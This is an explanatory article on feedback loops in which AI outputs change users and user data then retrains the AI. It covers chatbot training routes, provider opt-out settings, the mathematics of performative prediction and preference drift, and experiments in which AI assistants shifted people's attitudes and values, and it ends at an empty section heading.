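# Feedback loops between AI systems and their users: effects on behaviour, attitudes and values

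## What the loop is and how a chatbot learns from its users

A feedback loop between an AI system and its users is a cycle in which the system's outputs change people, and data from those people then change the system. Researchers first studied these loops in recommender systems, the software that picks videos, songs or products for each user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have since extended the question to language and opinion, because the companies behind them train new versions on conversations with the public. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe a "potentially endless" cycle in which people's choices supply the training data and the trained system shapes their next choices.

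Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to prepare for a job interview, and it answers with a bulleted list. She finds the list easy to skim and presses the thumbs-up button. After some months of this, she finds ordinary paragraphs tiresome. She rates lists higher than she used to and starts using them in her own emails. The developer pools her ratings with those of many other users and trains the next version on them. That version produces lists more often, even for people who never asked for one, and some of them come to prefer lists too.

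The loop has four links: an output reaches a person, the person changes, the change shows in data that the developer collects, and the data change the model. The loop exists only if all four hold. The change in the person is easy to overlook. If the woman had always liked lists, her thumbs-up would have given the developer accurate information about her and the next version would have suited her better, but the system would only have adapted to its users, without changing them. Most evidence bears on one link at a time, so it doesn't establish the whole loop. For example, an experiment can show that a chatbot shifts people's opinions, and a privacy policy can show that the developer may train on chats.

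### How developers train a chatbot

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it is likely to produce next. Training means adjusting those numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and further evaluation and improvement after release.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, a little better. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, describes its pretraining material as mostly publicly available information, including raw web pages. A model at this stage continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Fine-tuning trains the model further, so that it answers questions, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired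 with good answers that people have written.

For many requests nobody can write down the one right answer, but people can say which of two answers they like better. Learning from human feedback builds on this. The developer collects many such comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and in the usual formula the probability that a person favours answer A over answer B is

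P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because strong optimisation otherwise tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

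The score estimates what people will favour, which is not always what is true or good for them. The estimate is based on what a particular group favoured when they made their comparisons. If the chatbot has since changed their taste, the next batch of comparisons will record the new taste, and a reward model trained on that batch will score responses by it.

### The routes by which user data return

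Ratings are the most visible way a chatbot learns from its users. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, which announced that the company would train its chatbot Copilot on consumer data, notes that models can learn, for example, from pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down choices. Companies often collect the surrounding text along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train its Claude models on it.

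Users also give signals without meaning to rate anything. They send a heart, ask the same question again, carry on talking or leave, and developers can turn each of these reactions into a number. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a pipeline that turns interactions with a coding assistant into a training signal and produces a new version of the model every five hours.

Edits carry more information than ratings because they show both the model's text and what the user wanted instead. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training by default on data from individual users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, including the outputs they accept or modify. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and reports that users then accepted more of the model's suggestions in several programming languages. This increase is evidence that the data changed the model, but it doesn't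 show whether the model had also influenced the programmers.

Chatbots can also learn from whole conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it, unless you opt out". Microsoft expects Copilot to pick up colloquial phrases and local references this way. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models, so the data reflects the reviewers' tastes as well as the users'.

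Finally, chatbots can learn from what people publish. Someone who posts an essay, a product review or a piece of code that a chatbot wrote or influenced adds it to the web, where developers gather text for the next round of pretraining. Meta's training sources include publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts, as well as people's interactions with its AI features. This route is slow and hard to trace, and turning off training in a chatbot's settings does not stop developers from collecting text that the user publishes elsewhere.

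### What the loop is not

A chatbot may persuade a man to stop opposing a new tram line. If the chat isn't used for training, because he opted out or the developer discarded it, and he never writes about it in public, the next version of the chatbot is unaffected. This is one-way persuasion. It can do plenty of harm or good, but its effect does not build up from version to version.

Many chatbots also store notes about a user and bring them into later conversations, so a user who likes lists gets them without asking. This memory changes the answers that user gets, but it doesn't change the model's parameters or anyone else's answers. Copilot has separate settings for training and personalisation. Microsoft explains that if a user refuses training but keeps personalisation, Copilot remembers recent conversations but the company does not train on them. Memory may still strengthen that one person's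 habits, whereas retraining can pass some users' habits on to everyone.

Model collapse is a separate process in which models degrade because developers train them on text that earlier models produced. Rare words and unusual ideas appear less often in a model's output than in the human text it learned from, so the next model is trained on fewer of them and produces fewer still, and errors accumulate. Pedreschi and colleagues mention this risk for chatbots as synthetic data make up more of the training material. Unlike model collapse, the loop between a system and its users requires people to change, and it can occur without any decline in the quality of the output. The two processes can overlap where people publish chatbot text and developers collect it.

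### Preferences, attitudes and values

The change in the person can be slight or serious. A preference ranks the options in a choice, as when the woman favours a list over a paragraph. An attitude is a person's evaluation of a particular thing or issue, such as her view that the congestion charge in her city is a bad idea. A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that a person uses to settle conflicts across situations. Someone who puts security first may take a permanent post over a better-paid contract, and for the same reason keep money in the bank when it could earn more elsewhere.

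Ratings and clicks record preferences fairly directly but reflect attitudes and values less clearly, and a preference can change without a change in the value behind it. If our security-minded jobseeker learns that the firm offering the permanent post is about to fail, she will switch to the contract, though she values security as much as before. Preference drift is a gradual change in what people favour because of exposure to a system's outputs. Saying that it has occurred is therefore a weaker claim than saying that values have changed. It still implies that the system caused the change, and tastes also shift with age, fashion and friends.

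### From recommender systems to chatbots

Librarians and advertisers shaped people's choices long before software did. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, AI has made recommendations more pervasive, more persuasive, faster and easier to trace, and the whole system more complex. A recommender can steer a large part of the population at once, record what it suggested and what people then chose, and be retrained with little human oversight.

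One case they review is a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day, officers go to the districts with the highest predicted crime. They find crime there because that is where they are looking, and their reports lead the system to send them back. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical one. This can happen without any change in residents' behaviour, because the system determines where officers look. Similarly, a chatbot that answers mostly in lists will collect ratings mostly of lists, and an analyst could mistake the result for a change in users' taste.

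A full loop is difficult to observe. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the platform had just recommended, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models. They call for studies that follow recommendations, reactions and retraining through every cycle. For now, much of the work relies on simulation.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, built a simulation from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. A simulated user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses without it. The recommender retrains at the end of each month for two simulated years. They repeated the simulation with eight recommender designs and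 measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user consumes all the items in her history equally often and approaches 1 when a few of them dominate.

At the end of the two years, the simulated music listeners who relied more on recommendations had more varied histories. Earlier studies had reported the same apparent benefit. However, each user's variety fell month by month, in both datasets and with all eight designs. The recommender cannot explain all of this narrowing, because Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody follows a recommendation. Some of it must come from their rule for how users choose alone, which draws 40% of the candidate items from the user's own most frequent choices and another 40% from what is popular with everyone. The recommender's own effect is easier to see in total demand on the Amazon data.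 With one design, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. The simulated users follow a rule for taste that the authors wrote, so the simulation can show what retraining would do to people who behave that way, but not whether real people behave that way.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. A chatbot writes what it shows instead of choosing it from a catalogue, as a recommender does, and its users' written replies become training text. Users' reactions also often reach the chatbot through a reward model, which has errors of its own. The mechanism is the same in both systems, but there is no reason to expect the same numerical results.

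### Which providers train on conversations, and how to refuse

Chatbot developers normally train on consumer chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some without letting them opt out. In September 2026, Begeek's *Données personnelles* listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as using conversations by default, each with its own privacy settings.

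Sources describe Claude's consent model for training differently. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training on user data as a choice that new users make when they sign up and that existing users had to make to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it.

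Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Google saves a user's chats and whether it can use them for training. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a check of Google's help pages by the anoni.net community on 8 November 2026, found no option to keep the chats but exclude them from training, although ChatGPT offers one.

| Product | Default for personal accounts | How to refuse | What the company may still use |
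|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone"; or use Temporary Chat | Whole conversations that the user rates |
| Gemini (Google) | On for adults | Turn off Keep Activity; or use Temporary Chat | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats |
| Claude (Anthropic) | User chooses; training allowed unless disabled | Privacy settings; or use an incognito chat | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
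| Copilot (Microsoft) | On | Privacy settings, with separate switches for text and voice | Conversations, for product improvements other than AI training |
| GitHub Copilot (GitHub) | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ | Privacy settings | No exception listed |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On | Depends on the country; users in the EU can object | Public posts, unless the user objects where the law allows it |

Business customers contribute little to this loop. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, and GitHub exempts its Business and Enterprise plans. The feedback therefore comes mainly from private users who did not opt out of training, and from those who opted out but still use the rating buttons. Their tastes may differ from those of other users.

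Opting out of training also mainly affects future training. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations. Anthropic's also keeps previously stored chats out of future training runs, but *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* states that the data remain in models that Anthropic has already trained or begun to train.

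## The mathematics of retraining a model on people it has influenced

Outsiders can rarely observe a full loop, so researchers have also used equations to work out what repeated retraining would lead to if the system changed people by a given amount.

### Predictions that affect their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

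Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, and training looks for the parameters, θ, with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then leads from version t to version t + 1 by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ)

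A stable point is a model that this retraining rule leaves unchanged, because its predictions already fit the data that its use produces.

Suppose a music service predicts how many hours of jazz a listener will play next week, and puts more jazz in front of her the higher the prediction is. Left alone, she would play 1 hour. Each predicted hour adds half an hour:

hours played = 1 + 0.5 × hours predicted

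The service trains its first model on data from before it recommended anything, so the model predicts 1 hour, and she plays 1.5. The next version predicts 1.5, and she plays 1.75. Later versions predict 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A prediction of 2 makes her play exactly 2 hours, so 2 is the stable point. The model is then perfectly accurate, so comparing its predictions with her behaviour would not reveal that half of the listening it predicts is its own effect.

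*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the history of the versions is more informative. Predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 hours rise by 0.5 and then by 0.25. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the strength of the influence, 0.5. Without that influence, she would play for 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 hour. This only works if her own taste and her responsiveness stay the same across the three versions, so the estimate will be wrong if, for example, she takes up the saxophone in the meantime.

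### When retraining settles and when it runs away

If each predicted hour adds ε hours instead of half an hour, the stable point is 1/(1 − ε) hours. At ε = 0.9, retraining still converges, but to 10 hours, ten times what the listener would play by herself. So retraining can converge even when the influence is large.

At ε = 1 there is no stable point, and the predictions rise by one hour per version indefinitely. Above 1 they accelerate. With ε = 1.5 they go 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1, and the tenth retraining gives a prediction of 171 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. A real listener would stop responding long before that, so where the equation predicts endless growth, actual listening would be pushed up against some limit that the equation leaves out. Models of how populations come to share false beliefs have a similar threshold in how much people trust the system.

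Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. They call the data ε-sensitive if a change of one unit in the parameters shifts the distribution by at most ε. To measure the shift they use the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of sand. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/L

The error function must be shaped like a bowl. Here γ is its least curvature, and L limits how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. In the jazz example γ and L are equal, so the threshold is 1.

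Retraining can also swing back and forth when people react against a prediction. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, much as drivers avoid a road that an app has marked as busy. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails. This matters for chatbots because the error of a large neural network is not a simple bowl-shaped function of its parameters.

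Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit model while applicants adjust their records in response. They used real credit data on 18,357 people but generated the applicants' reactions with a formula. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but failed to converge when they reacted strongly.

Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, which can prevent a runaway even when influence is strong. With ε = 1.5 and a penalty that halves every prediction, the jazz model settles at 2 hours. The listener then plays 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 hours, so the model is stable but predicts only half the actual listening time. Hardt argues that the model still ranks items in the right order, even though its absolute predictions are wrong. If clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on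 the item's quality, repeated retraining with such a penalty eventually ranks items by quality.

This encouraging result assumes that people are equally easy to influence about every item. Hardt also covers the case where they are not, in which the ranking can change. For example, people might play a good song for 1 hour unprompted, with sensitivity 0.5, and a weaker one for 0.8 hours, with sensitivity 0.7. Because people are more easily influenced about the weaker song, ordinary retraining ranks it higher, settling at 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 hours, compared with 2 hours for the good song.

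### Stable points and optimal points

A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data it brings about. Another model would bring about different data, and might have a smaller error on those. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data that it brings about.

In the jazz example the two are the same, because the error at 2 hours is zero. They differ when a prediction also changes how predictable people are. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can represent whether a viewer finishes a film. Suppose she finishes a comedy with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and a documentary with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ for comedies and 0.5 − θ for documentaries. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that she finishes 75% of comedies.

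The optimal value is θ = 0.33. That model is biased, since it predicts that she will finish 83% of comedies and she finishes only 77%. But its average squared error is lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction pushes her towards always finishing comedies and never finishing documentaries, which makes her easier to predict. A developer who chose the model with the lowest error on the data it brings about would therefore reward models for making people more predictable. Plain retraining does not reward this, because it treats each batch of data as given, but it still changes people's behaviour.

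Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two points are close together if the influence is weak and the error function is well behaved. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) contains a regression problem in which retraining finds the optimum if the model shifts only people's average response, as in the jazz example, but misses it if the model also shifts the spread of responses.

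*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an extreme case in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the largest error. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and neither kind of point depends on whether two hours of jazz are good for the listener.

### A model in which preferences drift

The jazz listener responds only to the current prediction, so if the service stopped recommending jazz, she would go back to 1 hour. Perdomo and colleagues assume throughout that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. Their framework therefore covers influence but not lasting change in what people want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes lasting change. In each round of its model, users choose one of several outputs, the developer retrains on the choices, and the users' preferences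 move towards what the new version produces.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| pₜ(x) | share of output x among everything version t produces | 0.6 lists, 0.4 paragraphs at the start |
| φ(x) | features of x, such as tone or topic, as a vector of length 1 | (1, 0) for lists, (0, 1) for paragraphs |
| wₜ | users' preferences, as weights on the same features | (0.6, 0.4) at the start |
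| rₜ(x) | reward of x: multiply wₜ and φ(x) feature by feature and add up | 0.6 and 0.4 at the start |
| K | number of outputs users choose from | 2 |
| τ | sharpness of choice: how strongly a higher reward attracts users | 1 |
| η | fraction of training data that comes from users' choices | 1, later 0.5 |
| p_ref(x) | share of x in the reference data, which come from outside the loop | 0.5 each |
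| β | drift rate: how far preferences move in one round, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

Users pick output x with a probability equal to e^(τ rₜ(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all K outputs on offer. With two outputs and τ = 1, this is the formula that reward models use for comparisons. The retraining equation is

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

Hₜ(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of x. It is the average, over random draws of the K − 1 competing outputs y from version t, of

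K e^(τ rₜ(x)) / (e^(τ rₜ(x)) + the sum of e^(τ rₜ(y)) over the competitors)

If users like x better than its typical competitor, Hₜ(x) is above 1 and the share of x grows. Preferences then follow the equation

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β mₜ₊₁

where mₜ₊₁ is the average of φ(x) over the new version's outputs. Wei and colleagues also shorten wₜ₊₁ to length 1 if it is longer, which this averaging never makes necessary.

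### Two rounds by hand

Take the lists and paragraphs from the job-interview example, treated as unrelated, and let all the training data come from users' choices. The chatbot offers two drafts at a time. Both are lists with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and one of each appears with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. When users see one of each, they choose the list with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.550. The lists' share of the chosen drafts, and so of the next version's output, is

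0.36 + 0.48 × 0.550 = 0.624

Preferences move halfway from 0.600 towards 0.624, which gives lists a weight of 0.612 and paragraphs 0.388. In the second round, both drafts are lists with probability 0.389, and one is a list and the other a paragraph with probability 0.469. Users offered one of each choose the list with probability 0.556, so the share of lists rises to 0.389 + 0.469 × 0.556 = 0.650.

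If half the training data in the first round instead comes from a reference set with equal numbers of lists and paragraphs, the share of lists becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.624 = 0.562. The share therefore falls even though users still choose lists more often.

| Lists' share of output | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices only, preferences drift | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.650 | 1 |
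| Users' choices only, preferences fixed | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.647 | 1 |
| Half reference data, preferences drift | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.541 | 0.5 |

Lists still come to dominate when users' preferences are fixed, because a mild preference is applied repeatedly to the model's own output. A developer who saw lists spreading therefore could not conclude that users had changed. Drift in users' preferences mainly speeds up the spread, with the share of lists passing 90% in round 9 instead of round 18.

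Drift can also change which item comes to dominate the output. Suppose 90% of the output is lists but users slightly prefer paragraphs, by 0.55 to 0.45. With fixed preferences, the share of lists falls every round and they eventually vanish. With drift, the share dips to 0.896, but by then users have seen so many lists that they prefer them, and the share rises to 0.912 and eventually to 1. Users end up preferring lists because the first version mostly produced lists.

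### The two main theorems

Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data come from users' choices, if an item has a large enough head start in both share and preference, and no other item has the same features, its share goes to 1 and users' preferences come to match its features exactly. If two items have the same features, users have no reason to prefer one over the other, and the model can keep both. The model then converges on a kind of content, such as lists, rather than on one particular text.

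For two unrelated items with K = 2 and τ = 1, the guarantee covers only starting shares above about 95%, so it does not apply to the 60% start. Lists still win from there because the share of lists grows while users prefer them, and preferences that move towards a share above one half continue to favour lists.

By contrast, their theorem on reference data shows that if such data make up a large enough part of every training set, the system has exactly one stable outcome and approaches it from any starting point. The proof compares two copies of the system with different histories. Both receive the same reference data each round, which brings them closer together, while users' choices and drifting preferences can push them apart. With enough reference data, the pull together is stronger than the push apart, so the copies converge.

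At τ = 1, the theorem requires more than 99.7% reference data, because its proof allows for the worst possible case. The equations for lists and paragraphs can be solved directly, and they show that about 20% balanced reference data brings the shares back to half and half from any start. With 10%, the outcome still depends on the starting point, and the item that starts ahead in share and preference settles at about 87%.

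Wei and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining image generators on ten classes of pictures, and also report runs with a small language model. In each round of the main experiment, the generator made 10,000 images, a formula standing in for users selected 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the formula initially favoured airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when it initially favoured cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, all ten classes kept roughly equal shares in both cases.

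These runs show that the retraining half of the equations holds up with real generators and imperfect training. They provide less evidence about preference drift, because the drift rate was 0.01 and at least 82% of the preference vector was still the one the researchers had put in after 20 rounds. A faster rate of 0.3 slowed the airplanes' rise, since the early output was mixed and pulled preferences towards variety. The theorem also doesn't explain the result with 90% reference data, because at the choice sharpness of 5 used in the experiment, it would apply only if users' choices supplied less than one part in ten billion of the training data.

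### What the equations assume about people

The features in φ never change, so users may come to weigh tone or topic differently but cannot start to care about something the features leave out, such as whether a claim is true. The model also uses a single set of preferences for all users, so it cannot represent a population that splits into camps. Wei and colleagues discuss extensions to several groups and to people who respond less as the gap grows or shrinks.

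The most consequential assumption is the drift rule, which Wei and colleagues postulate rather than estimate from data. Under this rule, people come to want more of whatever they see, at a constant rate. Someone who grows tired of lists would need a different equation, which could push the system back towards variety. The experiments they cite as motivation show that exposure to AI text can shift opinions, which is some support for a β above zero. But β also depends on how long a round lasts, and the theory does not determine whether β is 0.5 or 0.0005 for a chatbot retrained every few months.

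### Reference data as an anchor

Reference data also stabilise other models of retraining. Hardt considers a language model that trains on a mixture of fresh human text and its own output, with no users choosing between answers. If 10% of each training set is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. The gap shrinks much more slowly if the developer keeps all earlier data and adds new data in the same proportion. The number of rounds must then grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, because the old synthetic text stays in the pool. In a separate model of retraining, *NOVA* (2026) proves that lock-in occurs without a persistent base distribution and that distortion stays bounded with one.

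Hardt's result assumes that fresh human text always comes from the same distribution. If the people who write it have picked up the chatbot's habits, their text carries those habits back into training, and the distribution shifts with the model. The result therefore depends on whether the data come from outside the feedback loop, and text written by people may not.

When there is a single stable outcome, it depends on what the reference data contain, so whoever selects those data influences where both the model and its users end up. Wei and colleagues used this deliberately, giving each class of image a collection cost and looking for the cheapest reference set that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output or more. With equal numbers of every class, 50% reference data left all four below 8%. A reference set weighted towards the four classes met the target with 33%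 reference data, at about two thirds of the cost of using 80% unweighted data.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines how much a bias, such as how often a model labels female doctors as nurses, can grow when the model's outputs enter its later training data. In the paper's set-up, people post photos online and tag some by hand, while a model tags others. Each round, the developer adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels, then retrains the model on all the data so far.

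Let δ be the largest expected difference between the bias of a newly trained model and the bias of its training data, for the size of the first dataset. If this difference doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias never departs from that of the original human data by more than

((m + k)/m) × δ

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 2δ. With nine model labels for every human label, the limit is 10δ, so a model that starts out 2 percentage points off could end up as much as 20 points off. Without any new human labels, there is no finite limit.

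The size of δ depends on how the model picks its answers. If 67% of the health workers in a photo dataset are nurses, and nothing in the photos distinguishes nurses from doctors, a model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the proportion labelled as nurses rises to 83%. A model that labels a random 67% as nurses is less accurate on individual photos but keeps the proportion at 67%. In Taori and Hashimoto's text experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over rounds of retraining, but grew less when the model sampled its words at random than when it searched for the most likely continuation. Training chatbots on a reward model may weaken the protection that sampling gives, because it moves them away from the range of human answers and towards the ones people favour.

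The bound doesn't cover changes in the people who produce the data. Taori and Hashimoto assume that human labels always come from the original distribution and that the model does not affect which photos people take. If users adopt the model's bias, the m human examples will carry it too, and the bound no longer applies.

### Failures when users and system want the same thing

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, models an AI and users who have the same goal. Any bad outcomes in the model therefore can't be blamed on a conflict of interest, such as one between a company that wants attention and users who want answers. In the model, users adapt their behaviour to the system, a prompt doesn't fully reveal what its writer wants, and the developer retrains greedily, on whatever has looked best so far, without trying alternatives to learn from them.

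They find that, in every version of the problem they consider, the system has a positive probability of settling on an outcome worse than the best one available. Suppose a chatbot answers requests for a weekly plan with a table, but many users would do better with a short paragraph. These users learn to work with tables and phrase their requests accordingly. The chatbot never tries a paragraph, so it never collects data showing that a paragraph would have been better.

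In some versions of the problem, retraining even converges to an outcome strictly worse than the starting point, so everyone would have been better off if the developer had kept the first model. Banihashem and colleagues show that these cases are more than isolated numerical coincidences, but their mathematical model is stylised and provides no estimate of how often real systems resemble them.

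## Experiments on whether AI changes people's attitudes, judgements and values

Theorists who model drifting preferences choose the rate at which people come to want what they see. Experiments on people can begin to measure that rate. Most of them test only one link in the feedback loop, the effect of a system's output on the person who receives it. Researchers randomly assign people to different outputs, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the outputs and not to who chose to use the system.

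Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated group outscores a random person from the other group 50% of the time when there is no effect, about 56% when d = 0.2, and about 64% when d = 0.5.

### Attitudes after writing with a biased assistant

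Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Depending on the participant, hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

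People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had the opposite effect. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted attitudes by d = 0.22 and 0.19, and shifted the opinions in the posts by about d = 0.5.

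The difference between these figures matters for the next step in the loop, when a developer collects data from people. The posts leaned further towards the assistant's view than their writers did, so a model trained on them would learn an exaggerated version of the shift in people's attitudes. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since one survey question measures an attitude only roughly. Convenience also played a role, because the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest.

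Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two experiments with 2,582 participants in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, another received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words that they could accept with the tab key, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

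People who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than the fixed list did, so the effect came partly from something about writing alongside the assistant, not only from the information in the arguments. Even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions shifted, but this is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may have differed from the others from the start.

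In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those without one did not.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Dolan adds that most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just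 change how you write*.

It is still unclear why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in their minds when they take the survey. Only in the last case would we expect the effect to fade as soon as people think about something else. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, and they used assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased. An ordinary assistant with a milder slant might have a smaller effect.

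### Values after a neutral conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without being told to persuade them. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner prefers to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

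The groups differed only during the second dilemma. Fifty people each discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other fifty read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value.

The questionnaire describes people with various goals, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each. Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into four groups of values: openness to change; self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power; conservation, which includes security and tradition; and self-transcendence, which covers concern for others. Their main measure, personal focus, is

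(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions in those two groups. A score of zero means that personal and social goals count equally, and rating everything one point higher doesn't change the score.

After the conversation, personal focus had risen more than in the group that only read, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). This extra rise came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and people reported hardly any less concern for others. Everyone worked through the third dilemma without AI, in about six minutes. By the end of it, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

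The effect faded partly because the reading group's personal focus kept rising, by 0.11 points between the second and third questionnaires. That rise accounts for about a third of the fading. The rest comes from a drop of 0.20 to 0.27 points among people who had used a chatbot.

The cause of the shift is less certain. A conversation took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time spent on a dilemma may itself make people focus more on personal goals. Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three chatbots shifted participants in the same direction because commercial models share a Western, individualist slant, but they did not test this. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

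The conversations also affected the wording of the advice people wrote, which shared more words with a participant's own chat than with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. If a developer later trained on this advice, the training data would contain some of the model's wording, even though the writers' priorities had already moved back.

### Moral judgements that stayed changed for two weeks

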